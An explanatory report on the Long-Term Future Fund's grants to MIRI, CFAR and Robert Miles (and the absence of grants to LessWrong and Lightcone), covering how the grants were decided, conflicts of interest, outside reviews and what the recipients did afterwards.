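# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to MIRI, CFAR, LessWrong and Robert Miles

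## The fund, the grants in question and how they were chosen

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and grants them to people and organisations working to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In practice this has mostly meant reducing catastrophic risks, above all from advanced AI. The fund is part of EA Funds, the donation platform of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. EA Funds reports that the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000 each.

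Anyone can give to the fund, though it has often depended on large gifts. Cryptocurrency donations increased its funds in 2018, and one gift of about $715,000 arrived in the middle of a grant round in early 2019. In 2022 about 45% of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a far larger grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The managers have kept more distance from Open Philanthropy since August 2023, partly to make funders and grantees more independent, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explained in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024.

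A small committee of fund managers evaluates the applications. Most of the managers have held other jobs in the field while spending less than half their time on grantmaking, on the theory that people close to the work judge it best. In 2018 and 2019 the committee could only recommend grants to CEA, which ran legal and charitable checks and then paid or rejected each one.

The committee is now winding the fund up. The fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, announced the decision in 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. His reasons were that other funders now run large programmes for the same kinds of grant, that the managers have other work they consider more valuable, and that the unusual grants he liked best caused CEA legal trouble out of proportion to their size. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through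 Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that one of the managers, Oliver Habryka, recently started. About $0.9 million more will seed a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. Parikh did not want the new team to use the old name because he thinks the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people.

### The recipients and their grants

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent most of these years on mathematical research into AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, teaches reasoning and decision-making in workshops. LessWrong is an online forum for writing about rationality and AI, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that Habryka heads. Robert Miles makes YouTube videos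 that explain AI safety to a general audience.

The fund's public lists for March 2017 to February 2021 and January 2022 to March 2024 contain the following grants to MIRI, CFAR, LessWrong and Robert Miles, along with one that the managers endorsed but the fund did not pay.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | MIRI | $488,994 | No informative write-up | Paid |
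| July 2018 | CFAR | $174,021 | No informative write-up | Paid |
| November 2018 | MIRI | $40,000 | Research directions in MIRI's latest update | Paid |
| April 2019 | MIRI | $50,000 | Unrestricted donation | Paid |
| April 2019 | CFAR | $150,000 | Unrestricted donation | Paid |
| April 2019 | Robert Miles | $39,000 | Video content on AI alignment | Paid |
| August 2019 | CFAR | $150,000 | Further support | Recommended only |
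| March 2020 | MIRI | $100,000 | Support for the institute | Paid |
| July 2020 | Robert Miles | $60,000 | Videos on AI safety | Paid |
| March 2023 | Robert Miles | $54,962 | More fellows to write for the website AISafety.info | Paid |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | Robert Miles | $121,575 | One-year stipend, contractors and other expenses for outreach | Paid |

The payments total $678,994 for MIRI, $324,021 for CFAR and $275,537 for Miles. Up to February 2021, the three together received 26% of the $4.24 million the fund had paid out. Neither LessWrong nor Lightcone appears as a grantee in these lists.

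The managers recommended a second $150,000 for CFAR in August 2019, but the payout total in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), which covers 13 grants worth $415,697, does not include it. Adding up the recommendations therefore overstates what CFAR got from the fund by almost half.

### From one manager to a committee

When EA Funds opened in February 2017, Nick Beckstead ran the LTFF alone. He was a program officer for global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy and also ran a sister fund for community building. More than a year later, the LTFF had over $1 million unspent and had made one grant, $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research groups.

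Evan Gaensbauer (2018), in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, argued against this arrangement in July, partly because staff had promised updates within weeks or months and had not delivered them. Two other Open Philanthropy officers, who managed the funds for global health and animal welfare, had paid out about $1.5 million and $750,000 that spring, so a busy day job could not fully explain the delays.

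Gaensbauer also found that the fund's web page contradicted Beckstead's update that April. The page warned donors who preferred established organisations that the fund might not suit them, because its manager had a record of backing newer ones. In the update, Beckstead said he would make grants about once a year, mostly to organisations he already knew and had supported. He would not review unsolicited proposals from projects of one or two people, because he had no time to vet them. He worried less about wasting money than about weak projects that would represent important ideas badly, or continue after failing and keep better projects from replacing them. Gaensbauer asked CEA to consider hiring more managers, and asked donors to hold off on donating until something changed.

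Beckstead answered the same day that he had already recommended grants that would use up the whole balance, and he agreed that a suitable manager with more time would be preferable. He said he had made so few grants because Open Philanthropy had more money and could pay for most of the ones he wanted to make. This answer was candid but awkward for donors, because if a manager can pay for nearly everything he likes with a larger funder's money, a gift to his fund changes little compared with what would have happened anyway.

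The July 2018 round followed the April plan. It gave $917,002 to four established recipients, with 53% going to MIRI, 19% to CFAR, and the rest to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and a project at CEA itself. Two thirds of the money in the table for MIRI and CFAR came from this one decision by one manager, who published little of his reasoning.

A committee took over that autumn and rushed its first round to finish before the end-of-year giving season. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) report, the fund received more than 50 submissions from smaller projects and granted $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 available. The managers held money back because they could not evaluate many promising applications in time. With more time and money, they would have liked to give smaller projects about $250,000. They suggested that future rounds give 40% to small projects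 and 60% to established organisations. In the next round, the established organisations (MIRI, CFAR and Ought, an AI alignment nonprofit) got 29%.

### The April 2019 round

That next round is the best evidence of how the committee worked, because its members wrote about it at length. Nearly 100 people and groups applied. Applications had been open for about a month when the gift of $715,000 arrived, and the managers reopened them for another two weeks. They scored applications from −5 to +5, then switched to individual budgets of 15% and 45% of the pool, so that less depended on agreement within the group. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) described the procedure on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion.

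The managers recommended 23 grants, worth $923,150, and CEA paid 21 of them, worth $875,150. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report explains why CEA did not pay the other two. One, $20,000 for work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the following round, but CEA judged it outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid for it instead. The other was $28,000 for copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to give as prizes at mathematics olympiads. A private donor funded it before CEA had reached a decision.

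Individual budgets suit a fund that looks for long shots, since a committee that needs everyone's agreement will tend towards grants that nobody objects to or is excited about. The managers of 2023 and 2024 still reasoned this way, though they voted on disputed cases. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the managers usually leaned towards funding when one of them was very excited and the rest were neutral. The managers gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the AI safety field, although two of the managers who had studied the application closely thought it fell short of the fund's bar.

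The drawback is that a grant can then depend on what and whom one person happens to know. Critics on the EA Forum objected in 2019 that applicants already familiar to the managers or their friends had an advantage. Habryka did not really dispute this, but replied that vetting a stranger took five to ten extra hours. If half of the applicants had been strangers, the committee of part-timers would have had 250 to 500 more hours of work. Beckstead had also given lack of time for vetting as the reason for turning small projects away altogether.

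The write-ups support the critics to a fair degree. Alex Zhu, one of the managers, recommended three independent researchers for $30,000 each, and in every case cited how much he learned from talking with them. One had founded a company with him. Researchers at MIRI, which received a grant in the same round, were to assess the quality of all three people's work. One of Habryka's reasons for another grant was that it costs less to find a new place for someone already trusted by people working on existential risk than to bring in an outsider.

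The fund also made grants to people Habryka did not know well. He did not know the organiser of the Harry Potter project and called the team the weakest part of his argument, but he saw little that could go wrong. He knew another applicant only slightly, and accepted a lighter check because the grant, at $10,000, was the smallest of the round. Being unknown was therefore a disadvantage, but less of one when the possible damage was small. An unknown organisation asking for the $150,000 that CFAR received would presumably have found it much harder to get a grant.

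Outsiders can make these criticisms only because the managers published so much. The manager keenest on each grant wrote its summary, time permitting. Matt Wage's were mostly a few sentences long. Habryka wrote at length and listed his doubts because he thought EA funders gave too little feedback. He tried to give his real reasons even when others would have been easier to defend. For instance, he wrote that he did not expect much from the alignment researcher Alex Turner's research direction. He backed Turner ($30,000) because of how Turner went about the work, and because researchers he trusted thought better of the direction than he did.

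Some commenters harshly criticized individual grants. One reader, who found the report more informative than a typical report from the charity evaluator GiveWell, worried that managers would explain less if those who explained the most also had to defend the most. Habryka (2020) did post shorter explanations for the November 2019 round, in *Long-Term Future Fund*. He attributed this to a lack of time, citing fundraising, internal restructuring and debates over the fund's scope, and did not mention the comments.

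That explanation is plausible, and the workload kept growing. By 2020 Zhu had left and Wage was chair, and the committee gained two members with backgrounds in AI safety that year (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). But monthly applications rose from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, and by then most grants were described in a single line. The hostile reception may also have mattered, though nothing the managers published shows that it did.

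### Sempere's review of the grantees

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) tried to find out what the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had achieved. Sempere deliberately limited the effort, searching briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and making few enquiries to the grantees themselves. Sempere then judged whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose or something of similar value.

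Sempere had some ties to the fund. It had granted him $41,337 in November 2020, and Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, had received grants in both rounds he examined. Sempere left out five grants, totaling $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

Of the other 23, six had gone better than expected, five as well as expected, three less well than hoped, and three had failed. Sempere found very little information on the remaining six, which accounted for 36% of the money, the largest share of any category. He put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing on a gut level but perhaps about right for a fund that deliberately takes risks.

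The success rate depends a good deal on whether one counts the six grants that Sempere could not judge. The 11 successes are 48% of all 23 grants, but 65% of the 17 he could judge. Those six grants did not necessarily fail. When he followed up on some of the quiet grantees, a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. One reader drew the opposite lesson from Sempere's, that so many successes meant the fund was taking too few risks. The categories cannot settle that disagreement because they measure results against expectations rather than the amount of good done, so a single grant could account for nearly all of the good and still count as one success among 11.

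Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private to spare grantees embarrassment, and published two as samples. One covered Miles's grant, which he rated more successful than expected, mainly because the audience for the videos had grown so much.

He published no rating for MIRI or CFAR, but if he used the published grant amounts, his category totals imply that he put CFAR's $150,000 grant under "very little information". The grant is too large for any of the four categories with a verdict, once Miles's $39,000 is subtracted from the top category's total. It can't be in the excluded group either, because the other four grants there would have to total $45,000, and no four from the two rounds do. MIRI's grants of $40,000 and $50,000 could each belong to several categories. His review did not cover the July 2018 round, which gave the two organisations a combined $663,015.

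## MIRI: funding an established research institute

Beckstead's July 2018 grant of $488,994 makes up 72% of what the fund paid MIRI. The committee that replaced him made three smaller grants, the last in early 2020.

The fund's public lists show no later grant to MIRI, but the lists are incomplete. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that 52 grantees, whose grants totalled $1.41 million, had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. MIRI is unlikely to be one of them, because it had announced Beckstead's grant itself and, according to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), large gifts in 2020 and 2021 allowed it to go six years without a fundraiser.

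### The July 2018 payout

Beckstead emptied both of his funds before he stepped down. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) presents these last grants as a single decision, with MIRI receiving about a third of the $1.44 million total.

He thought the recipients were much less short of money than they used to be, so he suggested that they use the grants to save employees time or make them more productive, for instance by subsidising childcare or better electronics. They could also raise salaries, or spend the money another way if that seemed better. He did not consider university groups, because university rules would have hindered this sort of spending.

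The grant amounts roughly followed each organisation's staff numbers, with some skew towards MIRI. Beckstead attributed the skew to donors' greater interest in the LTFF than in its sister fund, so it did not reflect a judgement of MIRI's research. For his opinion of MIRI, he referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups.

That summer, MIRI announced the grant together with $1.02 million from an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Another anonymous Ethereum investor had given $1.01 million a year earlier. MIRI wrote that the new money would help it stay in a solid position while it tried to greatly expand its staff.

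MIRI had just received $1.02 million, so it could already pay for childcare if it thought that was worth the money. Beckstead's suggestion may still have made a difference, since a nonprofit can be reluctant to spend donations on its own staff until a funder encourages it. But he could have made the suggestion without a grant. The payout makes more sense as a way to empty the fund before handing it over than as a response to a need at MIRI.

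### Habryka's case for MIRI

The new committee gave MIRI $40,000 in November 2018 for the research directions described in MIRI's latest update. The fund's managers called the research a promising approach and cited MIRI's view that it could use more money well. In April 2019 the fund gave MIRI an unrestricted $50,000, and Oliver Habryka argued for that grant in far more detail in the fund's report on the round.

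Habryka started from MIRI's aim of developing a basic theory of intelligent agents that explains a wide range of powerful phenomena. He compared this aim to the work of Turing, Shannon and von Neumann. He thought it plausible that people need such a theory before they can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, in a way that ensures a good long-term future.

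Habryka cited MIRI's algorithm for reasoning under logical uncertainty as evidence of progress. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of pi that nobody has computed. Ordinary probability theory does not cover it, because it assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence of their beliefs. MIRI's algorithm, known as logical induction, assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves or disproves them. It treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The result surprised Habryka, and although he was unsure how useful it would be for further theory, it made him less pessimistic about whether MIRI's methods could work at all.

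MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it offered little money, status or social stability. Habryka took this as a strong sign of integrity and expected them to make good decisions in other situations where incentives favored bad ones. He argued that MIRI's odd decisions would often be correct even when he could not understand them. He also credited MIRI with projects that helped create the community working on existential risk, including CFAR and LessWrong, which he ran himself. He thought its staff were exceptionally competent and its operations team was the best he had dealt with. MIRI also had backers he trusted, including Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

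The algorithm is the only one of these points that provides much evidence about MIRI's research. The aim explains why success would matter but doesn't make it likely. Working against one's incentives is good evidence of sincerity, which a funder has reason to care about. It is weaker evidence of being right, because people who can ignore money and status for years may also find it easy to ignore signs that their approach is failing. The list of backers adds some evidence if they had studied the research themselves, but much less if they were relying on MIRI's reputation or on one another.

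Habryka had to rely heavily on his trust in decisions he could not understand, because MIRI kept most of its newer research private. An outsider could not tell whether MIRI was withholding important results or had none to publish.

### Why only $50,000

Habryka called MIRI one of the most competent teams trying to improve the long-term future. He recommended only $50,000 because MIRI already had solid funding, and he expected an extra dollar to do less good there than elsewhere. He wrote that he would have thought very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to give away.

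EA funders usually reasoned this way. They tended to support an organisation only if it could show room for more funding, meaning that it could use more money before each extra dollar did much less good. Habryka thought this practice had helped many small organisations get started, but he was not sure it was right. He expected impact to be heavy-tailed, with a few organisations doing far more good than all the others. He also thought the value of an extra dollar depended largely on things that stay the same as an organisation grows, such as its core staff and its choice of problem. If so, funders should keep giving to the organisations they think are best long after the obvious funding gaps are filled.

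A hypothetical example shows how the two arguments conflict. Suppose that every doubling of an organisation's budget adds the same amount of good, and that this amount is proportional to the organisation's quality. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to quality divided by budget. If an institute has $5 million a year and a new project has $50,000, the next dollar does more good at the institute only if the institute is more than 100 times better. The dollar does five times as much good at the new project if the institute is 20 times better, but ten times as much at the institute if it is 1,000 times better, which can happen when impact is heavy-tailed.

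Now suppose the donor does not know whether the institute is 1,000 times better than the new project or only as good. If there is a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times better, its expected quality is about 101 times the new project's (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1), and a donation to either would do almost the same expected good. At 5%, a donation to the new project would do about twice as much expected good as one to the institute. At 20%, a donation to the institute would do about twice as much.

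Few donors could tell a 5% chance from a 20% chance here. Habryka doubted his own judgement too, because heavy tails only help a funder who can identify the organisations in the tail, and he had a lot of trouble putting limits on his uncertainty. He added that funders may need to watch organisations work for a long time before they can judge them, which favours supporting a broad range of them to learn. He also warned that large sums can harm an organisation by leading it to hire too many people or lose focus, attracting people with bad intentions, and raising the stakes of internal competition.

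He ended up confused about the value of giving MIRI more, and promised to think about it before the next round. The $50,000 looks like a compromise between the two arguments that fits neither well. If MIRI had little use for more money, the fund could have given it nothing and supported another small project or two, but if MIRI was far more effective than most projects, $50,000 was much too little.

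### What larger funders would have missed

Even if everything Habryka wrote about MIRI is right, the grant may have been a poor use of this fund. Small donors can give to MIRI directly, and Open Philanthropy already supported it. Small donors need a fund mainly to find projects that they and the large funders would miss.

A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's forum post audited the April 2019 recommendations by asking which grants neither individual donors nor larger grantmakers would have found or funded without the LTFF. The commenter excluded the $250,000 for MIRI, CFAR and Ought, which left 20 of the 23 recommendations and $673,150 of the $923,150, or 73%. Excluding four more grants that other commenters had disputed lowered the share to 58%. The commenter still considered this a great improvement on the previous year. The July 2018 payout, which went entirely to established organisations,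 would have scored close to zero.

The audit's assumption that small projects had no other source of money was wrong for some of them. Private donors funded two of the 20 when CEA did not. A third applicant, who was building a forecasting service for researchers, already had support from two other grantmakers and had applied because of logistical problems with them. Excluding these three lowers the share from 73% to 65%. The lower figure may be slightly too harsh on the fund, since at least one of the private donors knew that the project had applied to it.

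MIRI's $50,000 was only 5% of the money recommended in that round, so it took little away from the search for neglected projects. The objection applies much more strongly to the $488,994 grant.

### The 2020 grant

Helen Toner, another of the managers, wrote the case for the $100,000 grant in EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020). She called MIRI a challenging organisation to evaluate because much of its work did not fit an existing discipline, MIRI did not publish much of it, and the case for its importance rested on guesses about how AI research would develop. She thought there was enough evidence to support MIRI anyway, and cited the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires and a paper on decision theory that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted.

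The paper was better evidence than most of Habryka's, because a leading journal's reviewers had no obvious reason to share the committee's trust in MIRI. But it covered only a small part of MIRI's work, and MIRI warned later that year that its public research was not representative of its research as a whole.

Toner did not address Habryka's question about room for more funding. In the same report, Matt Wage justified a grant of the same size to 80,000 Hours partly by saying that it had missed its fundraising target and seemed to be running out of plausible funders. MIRI did not have this problem. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another funder of work on existential risk), and about $1.1 million from others. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, so the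 grant would have covered about five days of that spending.

There is little outside assessment to set against the managers' reasons, since Sempere kept any verdict on MIRI private.

### What MIRI did next

In December 2020, eight months after the last grant, MIRI announced that its main research programme had not worked. It had started the programme in 2017 to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. In gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI, a computer adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left.

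The fund had supported these research directions in November 2018, and they were MIRI's largest focus when it received the two unrestricted grants that followed. However, Habryka's best evidence of progress came from MIRI's older mathematical work on the theory of agents, so a good result in that work helped to justify grants that largely supported the other research. The work on agents continued, and in 2020 it produced new frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is true.

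Habryka judged the people more accurately. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up their favourite project after about three years and said so publicly, which is roughly how he expected MIRI's staff to behave. None of this shows that the grants were a mistake, because a reasonable bet can still fail. Nobody can trace a particular result to the grants, since all four together would have paid for about a month of MIRI's work at its 2020 rate of spending.

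After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI turned to politics and the public. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but the response to ChatGPT and to an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* had made them more hopeful about persuading governments. They now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon thought this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of. One dissenter within MIRI argued in a footnote that research was still the institute's greater strength, and wanted more technical work that could support regulation.

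MIRI has continued in this direction. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and MIRI's governance team drafted an international treaty. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily AI news and commentary service and reported six new governance papers and a newspaper article urging the United States to lead a global halt. MIRI now says its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

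The fund's managers could hardly have foreseen this in 2019, when they were backing mathematics and computer science. Whether it makes the grants look better or worse depends mostly on one's view of a halt. It also makes MIRI's past a poor guide for new donors. In the EA Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a critic questioned the case for funding it. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf conceded that its next projects would be unlike anything it had tried, and offered the book as partial evidence that it could succeed at something new.

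That fundraiser had a $6 million target. MIRI received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), one donor then gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and Dustin Moskovitz added $10 million. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. His gift was almost 15 times as large as the LTFF's four grants to MIRI combined.

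## CFAR, LessWrong and Lightcone

CFAR received two grants from the fund, totaling $324,021. Beckstead gave it $174,021 in the July 2018 payout that emptied the fund, and the committee gave it $150,000 in April 2019, the largest grant of that round. The committee recommended another $150,000 in August 2019. According to the fund's report on that round, it dropped the recommendation because a private donor offered to pay the full amount before CEA had finished its checks.

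The fund was one of CFAR's smaller backers. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, by June 2022 CFAR had received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The LTFF's two grants make up about 6% of the three funders' total. But the April 2019 grant arrived when CFAR was badly short of money. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who argued for that grant, was formally a CFAR employee.

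### The case for the workshops

Habryka thought CFAR's introductory workshops had done a lot of good, mainly by spreading norms of good reasoning. His example was double crux, a method for handling disagreements. Suppose two people disagree about whether schoolchildren should wear uniforms. They look for a second claim they disagree about, perhaps that uniforms reduce bullying, where either person would change their mind about uniforms if they changed their mind about that claim. Then they investigate whether uniforms reduce bullying instead of repeating their views on uniforms.

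He thought it possible that such shared norms produced most of the value of the EA and rationality communities, much as shared rules of evidence make science work. Arguments that AI could be catastrophic were hard to test by experiment, so their audience needed habits for assessing them in other ways. This benefit depends on the arguments being good. A group that will act on untested arguments may notice a real danger early, but it may also take longer to discover its own mistakes.

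Habryka wrote that the workshops had also made some participants much more effective, including people who already worked on existential risk. He said they had recruited others by turning passive members of the two communities into people with close ties to that work.

Alongside this praise, Habryka published serious doubts about CFAR in the Long-Term Future Fund report. He wrote that all of its founding staff had left, along with many other early employees. That was an overstatement, because co-founder Anna Salamon was still executive director. Habryka believed she had become less involved, but after talking to her he was no longer sure. He also had the impression that CFAR struggled to attract talented people, and that its staff had little interest in running more introductory workshops or improving them.

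Habryka also worried about what the workshops taught. The official material had long focused on personal productivity, while the early instructors passed on their concern for truth through conversation and the culture around them. The newer staff seemed to care less about this. If so, the workshops would lose much of the benefit he valued most.

These doubts weaken the case considerably, since he mostly praised what CFAR had done under people who no longer ran it. The deciding factor was the risk that CFAR would fall apart before anyone could find out whether it was still good.

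### An emergency grant

CFAR did not hold its usual fundraiser in autumn 2018. It had set up a panel to handle disputes in the community, and believed it had made significant mistakes surrounding one of the panel's decisions. Its staff felt it would be in poor taste to ask the community for money before they had investigated and published a statement.

Habryka agreed with them, but he thought there was a good chance that without a grant CFAR would have to lay off much of its staff or take some other irreversible step. He chose $150,000 because it seemed enough to fund CFAR until the next round, and he planned to use that time to form a firmer view of its future. He was also enthusiastic about the workshops for programmers that CFAR ran with MIRI. He expected MIRI to pay for these in any case, but they needed CFAR's instructors.

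This is a better argument for the grant than CFAR's record. A funder who is unsure about an organisation can sensibly pay to keep it open for a few months, because a scattered team is hard to put back together. Letting CFAR collapse would also have encouraged other charities to keep raising money while they investigated their own mistakes. But the extra months are only useful if the funder learns something during them. In August Habryka was still "relatively confused" about CFAR's long-term plans, and he recommended the same amount again.

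### Evidence for the benefits

CFAR's application for the August round had the most concrete evidence. CFAR reported that 27% of the people at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico had attended one of its workshops. It counted 24 graduates of its programmes who had later decided to work on AI safety. Sixteen of them were at MIRI, three were on OpenAI's safety team, and the other five were at four organisations. CFAR gave the fund confidential estimates of how much it had influenced each decision.

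The conference figure could mean that CFAR brought people into the field, or that people in the field liked going to CFAR workshops. The list of graduates is better evidence, though two thirds of them went to MIRI, which was running workshops with CFAR to recruit staff. Their value as recruits therefore depended heavily on MIRI's research, and MIRI gave up on its main programme the next year.

CFAR also chose whom to put on the list. Habryka recognized this problem elsewhere in the same report, when he considered about 60 testimonials that a productivity coach had published. He concluded that they should hardly change his mind, since none contained anything negative.

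Habryka relied mostly on trust in CFAR's case. He had learned a lot about long-term thinking from Salamon and had made many of his best strategic decisions at CFAR events, though he admitted that this probably would not persuade anyone else. He thought part of the difficulty was that CFAR deliberately avoided being "legible", meaning easy for outsiders to understand and measure. A bednet charity can report how many nets it has distributed, but CFAR's staff did whatever they judged best, so a donor had to assess their judgement. Habryka thought CFAR went too far in this direction, but he feared that simple targets would encourage people to game them.

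Readers questioned Habryka about this in the EA Forum discussion of the August report by the Long-Term Future Fund (2019). One asked what CFAR had invented, saying that double crux looked like finding the premise on which two people disagree, and that another CFAR technique was the "premortem" (imagining that a plan has failed and asking why) under a new name. Habryka replied that CFAR was mainly a school that adapted existing ideas and worked out how to teach them, so it shouldn't be judged on originality. He added that double crux requires finding a claim that would change both people's minds, not just a premise on which they disagree.

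The same reader wondered why CFAR charged for workshops when it could put its material online for free. Habryka said that CFAR discounted or waived the fee for promising people who could not afford it, and that few people read such material anyway. He said that several of his friends had ignored it for years until they went to a workshop, and that even established members of the EA movement had read almost none of it.

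Another commenter proposed giving CFAR a few tens of thousands of dollars to write good online lessons and then run a randomised trial comparing them with the workshops. Habryka was open to helping. His point about reading habits partly persuaded the commenter, who still thought a dollar spent on testing would do more good than a dollar spent on more workshops. That seems right to me, since the test would have cost a fraction of the $150,000 under discussion. But it would have measured only how well people learned the techniques, not whether CFAR changed a community's norms or anyone's career.

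### What became of CFAR

The pandemic stopped CFAR's in-person workshops about a year after the April 2019 grant. In *How is it going with CFAR?*, its staff described a sabbatical that was already partly planned and said they were considering online workshops and video mentoring. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $375,000 for general support in 2020. It valued the workshops mainly for drawing talented people towards effective altruism and more useful careers, and less for the norms that mattered most to Habryka.

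CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020, then quiet until mid-2025. According to *What's going on at CFAR?*, about 1,900 people had attended one of its programmes of four and a half days or longer. CFAR resumed with two pilot workshops, in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. It also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "the Center", because it no longer wanted to look like the only official centre for the subject.

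The new CFAR is small, and Salamon still runs it. In 2025 CFAR received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor, but its public fundraiser fell short of its goal. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, Kingsley and pregreene announced another workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026.

Some old complaints also resurfaced. In the discussion under *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, one critic wrote that CFAR had not given newcomers nearly enough say in how the group understood itself, and that this had distorted people's thinking. If the critic is right, CFAR had a problem with deference, even though it teaches people to reason for themselves. Another commenter, under an earlier announcement of free CFAR workshops in Prague, found little evidence that CFAR had improved its safeguards since the mishandled dispute.

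### Habryka's two roles

LessWrong received operational support from CFAR in 2019. Habryka wrote at the start of his case for the April grant that this arrangement "makes me technically an employee of CFAR". He added that LessWrong raised its own money and hired its own staff, and that he felt no pressure to go easy on CFAR, though he was slightly reluctant to criticise individuals harshly because he worked in the same building.

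His list of doubts supports him on the first point, since few people trying to protect an employer would publish it. But the disclosure omits a more practical conflict. If CFAR had collapsed, LessWrong might have needed another organisation for operational support. Ben Pace, who helped draft Habryka's write-ups in both rounds, also worked on LessWrong. The August case for CFAR refers to the April one without repeating the disclosure.

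The fund had only informal rules on conflicts of interest at the time. When a manager noted a possible conflict in a shared spreadsheet, the others considered whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. They had always accepted the manager's own view on whether to withdraw, though any manager could veto a grant. Usually, a manager who had worked with an applicant did not withdraw, and the fund noted the past work in the write-up instead. Habryka took part in the CFAR decision, recommending the grant and writing the case for it.

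*Request for Feedback* (Habryka, February 2020) set out a draft of formal rules. Managers would have to withdraw over a close family tie or a romantic relationship that was current or had ended within the past year. For housemates, close friends and recent collaborators, they would only have to disclose the relationship. The draft supplemented a general CEA policy, which covered direct financial and professional ties such as Habryka's to CFAR.

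One commenter on *Request for Feedback* called the draft too lax and wanted managers to also withdraw over close friendships and active collaborations. Habryka answered that usually only one manager investigated a grant closely, and often only that manager had the expertise to do so. If that manager withdrew, the grant tended to fail because nobody else argued for it, so projects would suffer for having got to know a grantmaker. Another commenter replied that a manager could give up their vote and still tell the others everything they knew. Habryka said that in his experience this did not happen, and that a part-time committee lacked the time to make it work.

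Habryka's argument is persuasive for friendships in a small field, where a strict rule might exclude everyone who understands an application, but much less so when the applicant employs the fund manager. CFAR was well known, and the other managers could have assessed it without him, though with some delay.

### Who paid for LessWrong and Lightcone

The LTFF's public grant lists show no grants to LessWrong or Lightcone. The lists leave out most of 2021 and the period since March 2024, but there is no evidence of a grant to either during those gaps. The closest the fund came was probably its 2019 grant to CFAR, which helped CFAR keep operating as LessWrong's host.

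Grants from related funders are easy to confuse with the LTFF's. In 2017, CEA's separate EA Grants programme gave Habryka £58,825 to develop LessWrong 2.0, a new version of the forum with better software, design and moderation. The programme also gave Pace £5,150 for related work. A $250,000 grant listed for October 2024 came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which has its own managers and money.

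Open Philanthropy paid far more than any of these. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records $4.5 million over two years, awarded in 2022, for work that included LessWrong and a set of shared offices. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) adds $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. The 2022 award alone averaged $2.25 million a year, more than half of what the LTFF has paid out in an average year to all its grantees, so the fund could hardly have replaced it.

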